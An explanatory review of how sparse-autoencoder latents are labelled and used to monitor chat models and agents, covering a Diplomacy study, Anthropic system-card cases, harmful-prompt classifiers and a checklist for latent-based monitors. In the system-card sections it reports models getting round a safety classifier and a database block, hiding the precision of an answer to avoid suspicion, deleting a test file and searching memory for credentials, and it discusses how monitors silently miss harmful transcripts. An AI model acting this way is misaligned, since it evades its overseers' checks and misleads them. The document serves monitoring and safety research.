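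Yan and colleagues ran the text of the games through a separate chat model, Gemma 3 27B, rather than using the Qwen model's activations. They read Gemma's activations with a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of 262,000 latents from a middle layer. If a latent for deception fires, Gemma's activations reflect something like deception in the text. If the agent planned a betrayal without any trace in its messages or written reasoning, Gemma's activations couldn't reflect it. The study therefore tests labels as descriptions of text and can't show whether they describe the agent's internal state. Dictionaries for smaller Gemma models and for other layers gave similar results, as one would expect if the information comes from the text.

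They cut each game into 1,024-token windows, starting a new window every 512 tokens. They kept only activations on the agent's own turns and dropped the system prompt, game updates and tool results. In the phishing example, this would remove the fetched email, but the plan to report it and the message to the colleague would still count in the same way.

Next, they reduced each latent to one number per game in four ways: whether it fired at all, its highest value, its mean and its sum. The choice can reverse a comparison. In 10,000 tokens, a latent that fires once with strength 8 has a higher maximum than one that fires 100 times with strength 1, but a lower sum (8 versus 100). The sum also doubles if the agent writes twice as much and the latent fires at the same rate, while the mean stays the same.

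The agent earned a small reward for each message and learned to send duplicates, so longer output may partly explain why about 60% of the latents rose over training. Yan and colleagues used all four measures, and the highest share of useful hypotheses came from combining the sum with a rank correlation with the training step.

A language model wrote new labels from the same Diplomacy games. It was told that the games came from an agent playing Diplomacy, and it also rated how interesting each latent was for understanding the agent. Yan and colleagues dropped the less interesting latents and had a language model group the rest by behaviour. One group of four latents covers the agent's habit of posing as Napoleon. Because the study relabelled the latents, it doesn't test whether labels from web text or ordinary chats would have worked.

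### How many of the interpretations held up

Each label or group of labels became a hypothesis about training, for example that imperial role-play increases. Yan and colleagues compared these hypotheses with others that a language model had drawn from summaries of the games. In the automatic test, three language models saw two 250-token samples, one from early in training and one from late, and had to pick the later one. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved their accuracy. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment also rated the hypotheses, and 32 volunteers tried a similar early-or-late task.

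| Source of hypotheses | Passed the automatic test | Experts found helpful | Experts found clear | Raised volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of latents | 26 of 29 | 85% | 83% | 7 of 12 |
| Single latents | 9 of 20 | 63% | 72% | Not tested |
| Summaries | 3 of 14 | 90% | 86% | 1 of 6 |

The automatic test is easier than it looks. For the role-play hypothesis, the late sample came from a passage where the latents fired, and the early sample came from a random passage. A judge who knows to look for royal titles would pick the right sample even if the agent had used them just as often at the start. This is useful for checking labels, because the 26 successes show that the labels describe the passages where the latents fire, but they are weaker evidence that the behaviour changed. When Yan and colleagues drew both samples at random, the average gain for hypotheses from latents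 was 7 points instead of 8, so they consider the results consistent. But both averages are far below the gains of 34 to 53 points they report for the best groups.

The volunteers' results are much less certain. With 277 responses for 18 hypotheses, or about 15 each, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. Two of the seven successful groups improved accuracy by only 12 and 15 points. The paper describes a comparison on identical pairs of samples, but subtracting the improvement from the accuracy gives about 48% in every row of its results. The improvements therefore seem to use one pooled baseline, so some of them may reflect how easy or hard the pairs were.

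Several hypotheses seem to have misled people. One group of latents, about switching into foreign languages, raised the language models' accuracy by 34 points but lowered the volunteers' accuracy by 28. Yan and colleagues explain that several of the pairs the volunteers saw contained no foreign language. According to the appendix, they chose those samples using the latents' activations. If so, some of these latents fired on text that their label didn't describe, which is a labelling error as well as a problem with short samples.

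The strongest checks of individual labels involve tool calls. One latent fired when the agent sent duplicate messages, and another when it wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned it nothing. Yan and colleagues confirmed both with a text search that doesn't depend on the dictionary. They also read examples of a latent that rose in the successful run but not in a second, unsuccessful one, and found it fired when the agent correctly used the tool that ends a phase. Unlike a label such as "strategic deception", these labels concern actions that leave an exact string in the transcript, so they are unusually easy to check.

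Finally, they added ten of the hypotheses to an untrained agent's instructions as advice, and its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They report a *t* of 2.91 from ten games with the advice and ten without. If the spreads they give are standard deviations, *t* should be only about 2.1, which is borderline significant. Even if the advice did improve the agent's Diplomacy play, that wouldn't show that the hypotheses are accurate labels.

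### Choosing latents by the calls an agent makes

Another way to avoid wrong labels is to choose latents by what the agent does. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) does this for over-calling, the tendency of agents to call tools they don't need. The researchers trained dictionaries on the model's residual stream and ranked the latents by whether the model went on to call a tool. This gave one set of latents for calling and one for not calling, which they validated with linear probes. They used both sets to estimate and counteract the model's bias towards calling tools regardless of the input.

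The ranking uses the relevant behaviour directly, so it needs no descriptions from web text. However, it identifies latents that accompany a call, and these could be about the request, the tool schemas or the call's format. In the study by Heindrich and colleagues, the latents for unanswerable questions also predicted the right outcome on one dataset, but many failed on others. Latents chosen on one collection of tools would need a similar test on new tools. Chopra's tool-calling run had only 50 training examples, so it isn't an adequate test of this.

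### Latents in Claude's search results

Anthropic has published the fullest examples for working assistants and coding agents. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a dictionary with about 3 million latents, trained on the middle layer of an early snapshot from post-training. The model and the dictionary are therefore much better matched than in most of the transfer tests. Anthropic interpreted the latents using the examples from an open dataset that activated them most strongly.

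In one test, an automated auditor gave the model made-up search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and told the user that research was going well. A latent for prompt injection fired on the search results. Before and during the answer, other latents fired whose labels described ignoring prompt injections, holding back one's true thoughts and giving fake explanations.

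The strongest examples for the prompt injection latents were messages in which a human tried to override the model's instructions. Anthropic reports that these latents also fired on injections in tool calls and search results. This is encouraging because a label based on human messages stayed roughly right for text from tools. But it only shows that the latents catch some injections. We can't tell how precise the label is on tool results without a count of how often the latents fire on harmless ones.

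Anthropic also asked the model to continue the transcript in other voices, for instance as a document analysing the conversation. In 12 of 30 such analyses, the model wrote that the answer could seem uncooperative or deceptive. This supports reading the latents as signs of concealment, although the model could equally have been judging the visible text.

Another latent in the same dictionary shows how hard it is to tell a wrong label from a real finding. Its strongest examples describe scams, often by someone with a false identity, and it promotes the words "fake", "false" and "disguise". Anthropic labelled it "fraud/deception". It also fired when users asked the model to play a human character for harmless reasons, such as customer service practice. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model links role-play with deception, and says it can't rule out that the model regarded the role-play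 as deceptive. More simply, the latent may represent pretending to be someone else, and most of the examples in the dataset may happen to be criminal. In that case, "assumed identity" would be a better label, and the activations on role-play would be unsurprising.

### Latents in Claude's coding sessions

Anthropic used latents on a larger scale in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). It listed concepts such as deception and reward hacking, and found latents for each using pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without. It then looked for training transcripts in which these latents were unusually active. Claude sorted the transcripts into clusters, and Anthropic removed those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. These clusters are examples of the phishing problem, which Anthropic handled by having another model read the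 transcripts.

The timing of activations was informative in several cases. In one session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but its overly broad search returned the answer to its task. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search, so Anthropic concludes this was an accident. Once the answer appeared, latents for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly. Latents for avoiding suspicion fired later, while the model widened its confidence interval so that its answer wouldn't look too precise. A single value for the whole session would not have shown this order.

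In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script, and the model planned to have the user add the flag instead. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, although the plan didn't mention them. Anthropic compared these latents with descriptions from an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe individual activations in words. The descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents reflected the model getting around a check, but not a belief that this was wrong. Readers can therefore infer too much about intent even when a label is accurate.

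In a session in which the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials, a latent labelled as unsafe and risky code was active. Turning it down made the model do the task by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused to continue. In some other settings, turning such latents up moderately made bad behaviour more common, while turning them up further led mostly to refusals. Someone who saw this latent fire and assumed that it was driving the search could have been wrong. Anthropic also found that the effects of individual latents often changed during post-training, though it gives no figures for how many changed or by how much. Output-side labels from an earlier version of a model may therefore no longer be accurate.

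In one coding task, the model deleted a test file, and the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens. A latent for knowingly breaking rules fired, but Anthropic found none for awareness of being graded and suspects that the dictionary was too small to have learned one. The mentions of a grader could instead be verbalizer errors, but Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because they are so frequent.

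These cases all make persuasive stories, and the visible text often supports them, but Anthropic selected them because something notable had happened. Its analysis gives no figure for how often the labels are right on agent transcripts in general. Measuring this would require a random sample of activations from such transcripts, including many unremarkable ones, and a judge who could see the surrounding calls and tool results.

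Labelled latents are also no longer the only way to read these transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) uses a natural language autoencoder, whose verbalizer writes a new description of each token's activation, so there are no fixed labels to become outdated. However, Anthropic's earlier card for Mythos Preview warned that verbalizers can make up details. In one Opus 5 session, the model got around a block on deleting rows from a production database, and the descriptions suggested that it believed the user had approved. The transcript contains no such approval, so either the model held a false belief or the verbalizer's descriptions were wrong.

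## Labelled latents as safety monitors

Monitoring with latents is harder than reading them in a session that already looks suspicious, because a monitor runs on every transcript, nearly all of them harmless, and its cut-off must be chosen in advance. People use latents for monitoring in three ways, and a wrong label causes different problems in each.

An alarm flags every transcript in which a single latent fires above some threshold. For example, someone searches the labels for "credential theft" and picks a latent to monitor. The label is the only reason for choosing that latent, so if it is wrong on agent transcripts, the alarm detects the wrong thing. Choosing the latent by experiment, as OpenAI did with the toxic persona latent, makes the alarm much less dependent on the label.

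A classifier combines many latents and learns how to weight them from examples that people have marked as harmful or harmless. It never uses the latents' written labels, so it could work well even if every label were wrong, although nobody would then understand why it flagged something.

Auditors search without a fixed target, looking for latents that are unusually active in a new model or a batch of transcripts and using the labels to decide what to read. A dull label on an important latent is worse than an alarming label on a harmless one. The alarming label wastes some time, but auditors soon find the mistake when they read the transcripts, which they would not open if the label were dull.

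### Classifiers for bioweapons-related prompts

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported preliminary work at Anthropic on telling harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones. They trained some classifiers on latents and others, called linear probes, on the raw activations from the same middle layer. Linear probes are the standard low-compute alternative to a dictionary. The team trained both kinds for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of a million latents.

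The training prompts were synthetic. On a test set translated into other languages and encodings, the latent classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. The raw-activation classifier classified a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia differently in standard spelling and in text-message shorthand, while the latent classifier correctly classified both versions as harmless. But on prompts written by people, which are the closest to real use, the raw-activation classifier did slightly better.

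These classifiers don't use labels, but they still depend on how the text is formatted. Bricken and colleagues found that if the model was trained with tags marking the human and the assistant, the text for the dictionary and the classifier needed those tags too. Adding the tags to the classifier's data improved its results. Training the dictionary on extra biology text also improved them, except on the human-written prompts.

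The latents also revealed a flaw in the data. A latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italic headers. It was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, mostly harmless ones, so the classifier had learned an artefact of how the data was made. The researchers found this by reading the prompts that activated the latent, in effect relabelling it using the classifier's own text.

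### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

The most discouraging test came from Google DeepMind in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests that used jailbreaks. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with different jailbreaks. Both sets included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

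A linear probe did better than the latents on the new prompts, with an AUROC above 0.999. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer accidental patterns than a probe that can use the whole activation. The best single latent couldn't even fit the training data. Classifiers using about 20 latents could, and did well on held-out prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts.

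The original Gemma Scope dictionaries for this model were trained on web documents formatted as user prompts. Smith and colleagues tried training new dictionaries on chats and training the original ones further on chats. Both helped about equally, and further training closed about half the gap to the probe. They recommend further training as the default because it is the easiest.

They also trained linear probes on the dictionaries' reconstructions to see how much relevant information the dictionaries lose. The table shows how much worse these probes perform than a probe on the real activations, presumably in AUROC.

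| Dictionary | Training prompts | Held-out prompts, same kind | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original dictionary, the loss is 27 times larger on new kinds of prompt than on familiar ones. A team that tested only on familiar prompts would have concluded that the loss was almost zero.

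Training on chats recovers only about a fifth of the lost performance in this table, but it closed about half the gap for classifiers that use latents. Its main benefit may be to concentrate the concept in fewer latents, as in the Qwen refusal experiment. This reading is tentative because the differences are small and the setup was noisy.

Smith and colleagues aren't sure why the latents did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions. Better labels wouldn't fix either problem. This experiment and similar results elsewhere led the team to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

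### Other comparisons with simple probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) ran the broadest comparison, with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B. They looked for an advantage for latents in conditions where probes might do poorly: little data, few positive examples, wrong labels in the training data, and test text that differed from the training text. Latents did better on some individual datasets, but the paper reports that adding latent classifiers to a collection of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement.

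A 2025 deployment had a better result. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system that looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to the Japanese company's AI agents. The classifier uses Llama 3.1 8B latents from a dictionary trained on English and Japanese web text. For privacy reasons, all its training examples were synthetic. The classifier generalised considerably better to real messages than probes on raw activations did, and Rakuten put it into use.

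Goodfire is describing its own product, and a smaller fine-tuned model matched the classifier on one measure and beat it on another. Personal data is easier to recognise than harmful intent, since a phone number looks much the same in a web page and a chat. Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from earlier ones, including the larger change in text, the smaller dictionary and the Japanese messages. In English alone, the latents had no advantage, even on synthetic data.

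An advantage of this design is that fine-tuning the agent leaves the monitor's activations unchanged, because Llama 3.1 8B only processes the messages and doesn't write the agent's answers. The drawback, as in the Diplomacy study, is that the monitor has access only to the text.

Simple probes seem to have become part of ordinary safeguards. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes follow-up work to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers that combines separate classifier models with linear probes. Probes are easy to retrain when the underlying model changes, whereas a dictionary may need further training and thousands of new labels.

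### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a share $p$ of transcripts is harmful, and a monitor catches a share $d$ of those and flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are really harmful, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, a million transcripts contain 100 harmful ones. A monitor that detects 90% of them catches 90. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 harmless transcripts, so its precision is 90/1,090, or about 8%, and reviewers read about 12 transcripts for each harmful one they find. If chat formatting raises the false-alarm rate to 1%, the monitor flags about 10,000 harmless transcripts, precision falls to about 0.9%, and reviewers read about 112 transcripts for each harmful one.

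A small shift in the latent's input could raise the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%. If the highest input in each harmless transcript follows a bell curve, the thresholds for those rates are 3.09 and 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so a turn marker that raised every input by 0.76 standard deviations would multiply the false alarms by ten. Detection would also rise, to about 98% if the harmful transcripts have the same spread, but precision would still be below 1%.

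Most of the published tests report AUROC, which doesn't depend on how rare harm is and can make a monitor look more practical than it is. If harmful and harmless scores both follow bell curves of equal width, the false-alarm rate is

$$f = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(d) - \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The table applies this to results from the two tests above, with 90% detection and one harmful transcript in 10,000.

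| Classifier | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, harmful intent, new prompts | 0.999 | 0.1% | 8% |
| Latents, translated and encoded bioweapons prompts | 0.96 | 12% | 0.08% |
| Probe on the original dictionary's reconstruction, harmful intent, new prompts | 0.951 | 14% | 0.06% |
| Raw activations, translated and encoded bioweapons prompts | 0.90 | 30% | 0.03% |

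Real scores don't follow perfect bell curves, so these figures are only rough estimates. Still, the drop from 0.999 to 0.951 would mean more than a hundred times as many false alarms. The toxic persona latent's 0.96 on jailbreaks is impressive for one latent, but by this estimate it would be far too low for an alarm on rare events.

Low precision matters less if another model checks the alerts. A first stage with a 1% false-alarm rate still spares the second stage 99% of the reading. But the second stage can't recover anything the first one misses.

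### When a monitor misses things silently

Reviewers complain about a rise in false alarms within days, but a fall in detection can go unnoticed because it can look like an improvement. If the turn marker lowers every input by 0.76 standard deviations, then under the same assumptions, false alarms fall from about 1,000 to about 60 and precision rises from 8% to about 55%. But the monitor catches only 70 of the 100 harmful transcripts, down from 90.

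When no latent covers the concept, the monitor may give no alerts, just as it would if the model were behaving well. Anthropic found the apparent gap for grader awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's dictionary only because it was also using a second method.

Reading random transcripts is a poor way to find the harmful ones a monitor misses. If 100 transcripts in a million are harmful and the monitor misses 10 of them, a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 unflagged transcripts to expect to find one, and about 10,000 even if the monitor missed all 100.

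Testing on known harmful cases is much more efficient. A team can write or collect harmful transcripts in the deployment format and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 29 out of 29, the team can be about 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of similar cases, because a monitor with exactly 90% detection would catch all 29 less than 5% of the time. The result doesn't cover kinds of harm that nobody thought to include in the test.

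Bricken and colleagues also gave their classifier the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activations that the dictionary leaves out. Where latents alone had done worse than raw activations, adding the error closed the gap. The error alone did about as well as the latents. They suspect that their training penalty shrinks each latent's strength and leaves traces of known concepts in the error, so this result doesn't show that the error contained new concepts. The error also has no labels, so using it gives up some of the readability that was the reason for using latents.

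### Searching for problems nobody has listed

Defenders of SAEs reply that most of these tests use them for the wrong job. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that latents work well for discovering unknown concepts but poorly for acting on known ones. Someone who can already describe harmful intent can collect examples and train a probe on the full activation, whereas an SAE's reconstruction of that activation can only lose information. But an SAE's dictionary, unlike a probe, can list the concepts that distinguish two sets of texts even if nobody has named them.

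The distinction fits the evidence reasonably well. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They then cleaned up the formatting, so the latents helped produce the probe's near-perfect score. Kantamneni and Engels found such flaws with simpler methods too, for example by reading the web text that most strongly activates a linear probe. This method works for checking a dataset whose examples are already labelled, but not for an open-ended search.

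Discovery depends on labels more than classification does, however. Peng and colleagues describe using latents to suggest which concepts predict how many people click on a headline. If a latent is labelled "protests" but fires on questions, the finding is wrong. Discovery is the best-supported use of latents, but it is also one where outdated labels can do the most harm, unless someone checks the important ones on fresh examples.

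Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview during training falls between an alarm and a search. Anthropic chose the latents using contrasting texts, so it didn't have to trust existing labels. For each latent, it flagged transcripts whose highest activation was in the top 1% compared with a calibration set. On text like the calibration set, each latent therefore flags about one transcript in 100 even if nothing is wrong. The same rate gave a simple alarm 0.9% precision. Anthropic could accept this rate because Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and people read only the most worrying groups.

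Exact labels matter less when people read the flagged text afterwards. In one transcript, the model needed to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead, and a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. Whether or not the model represented anything like guilt, the flag led reviewers to a faulty training task that might have taught the model to ignore restrictions.

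If a team resets a relative threshold to flag the top 1% of each new batch, the number of flags stays constant even when bad behaviour becomes ten times as common. Setting the threshold from a fixed calibration set avoids this, but a change in format can then raise the count even if bad behaviour hasn't increased.

### Can latents signal unfamiliar input?

A dictionary might at least help detect text unlike its training data. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tested this without labels. They trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories with almost no spelling mistakes, and trained dictionaries on the same text. They then added typos to new stories. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more latents fired over the course of a story.

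They combine reconstruction error and unusual latents in one score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median error on the training text and $p_i$ is how often latent $i$ fires there. At the same strength, a latent that normally fires on one token in 1,000 adds about three times as much as one that fires on one in ten (log 999 is 6.9, and log 9 is 2.2).

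With typos in 80% of words, a threshold two standard deviations above the normal mean flagged 99.8% of the altered stories and 2.3% of the clean ones. A threshold of three standard deviations reduced false alarms to 0.2% but caught only 88.6%. Subtler changes were harder to detect:

| Measure | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
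| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average, allowing for the normal spread in each direction. It needs no dictionary and does almost as well as the new score on heavily altered text. The new score adds little overhead for a team that already runs a dictionary, but it is a weak reason to train one.

The score also rose for Shakespeare and modern poetry, so it responds to style as well as mistakes. On Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on far more varied text, clean and misspelled stories overlapped more. The signal is probably even weaker between ordinary chats and agent transcripts, a comparison Suresh and colleagues didn't test. They also restrict the method to dictionaries with an L1 penalty. Under TopK, the number of active latents can't rise, so the method would lose at least that part of the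 signal.

A high score is better used as a reason to recheck labels and thresholds than as an alarm, because unfamiliar text isn't necessarily harmful and harmful requests can look ordinary.

### Checks for a monitor built on latents

These results suggest a routine for anyone who wants to use labelled latents on chats or agents:

1. **Score the old labels on deployment text.** The sample should include transcripts where the latent is silent as well as ones where it fires, since misses appear only in the silent ones. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting average label scores by how often each latent fires, because a few vague latents can fill most of what a reader sees. For an alarm, only the score of the chosen latent matters.

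2. **Relabel the latents that matter.** New labels should come from a range of activation strengths in deployment text, with the speaker and the tool visible. A dictionary with millions of latents doesn't need millions of new labels if the monitor uses 20 of them.

3. **Reset the thresholds.** Each role and format may need its own. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 harmless transcripts without a single false alarm.

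4. **Compare the monitor with a simple probe.** Both should get the same training examples, and the test should include new kinds of text, where most of the difference appeared in Gemma 2 9B. If the probe catches cases that the latents miss, the dictionary probably lacks or scatters the concept. A probe can be wrong too: Anthropic found that its probe for awareness of being tested was noisy and agreed only weakly with another method.

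5. **Track reconstruction error.** A sudden rise is a reason to repeat the other checks, especially if it occurs on template tokens or tool calls. A low error isn't proof that the monitor works. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

6. **Repeat the checks after each fine-tuning.** Changes to the chat template or the set of tools should also trigger them. Keeping one fixed set of harmless transcripts and one of known harmful cases makes it possible to tell whether detection or the false-alarm rate has moved.
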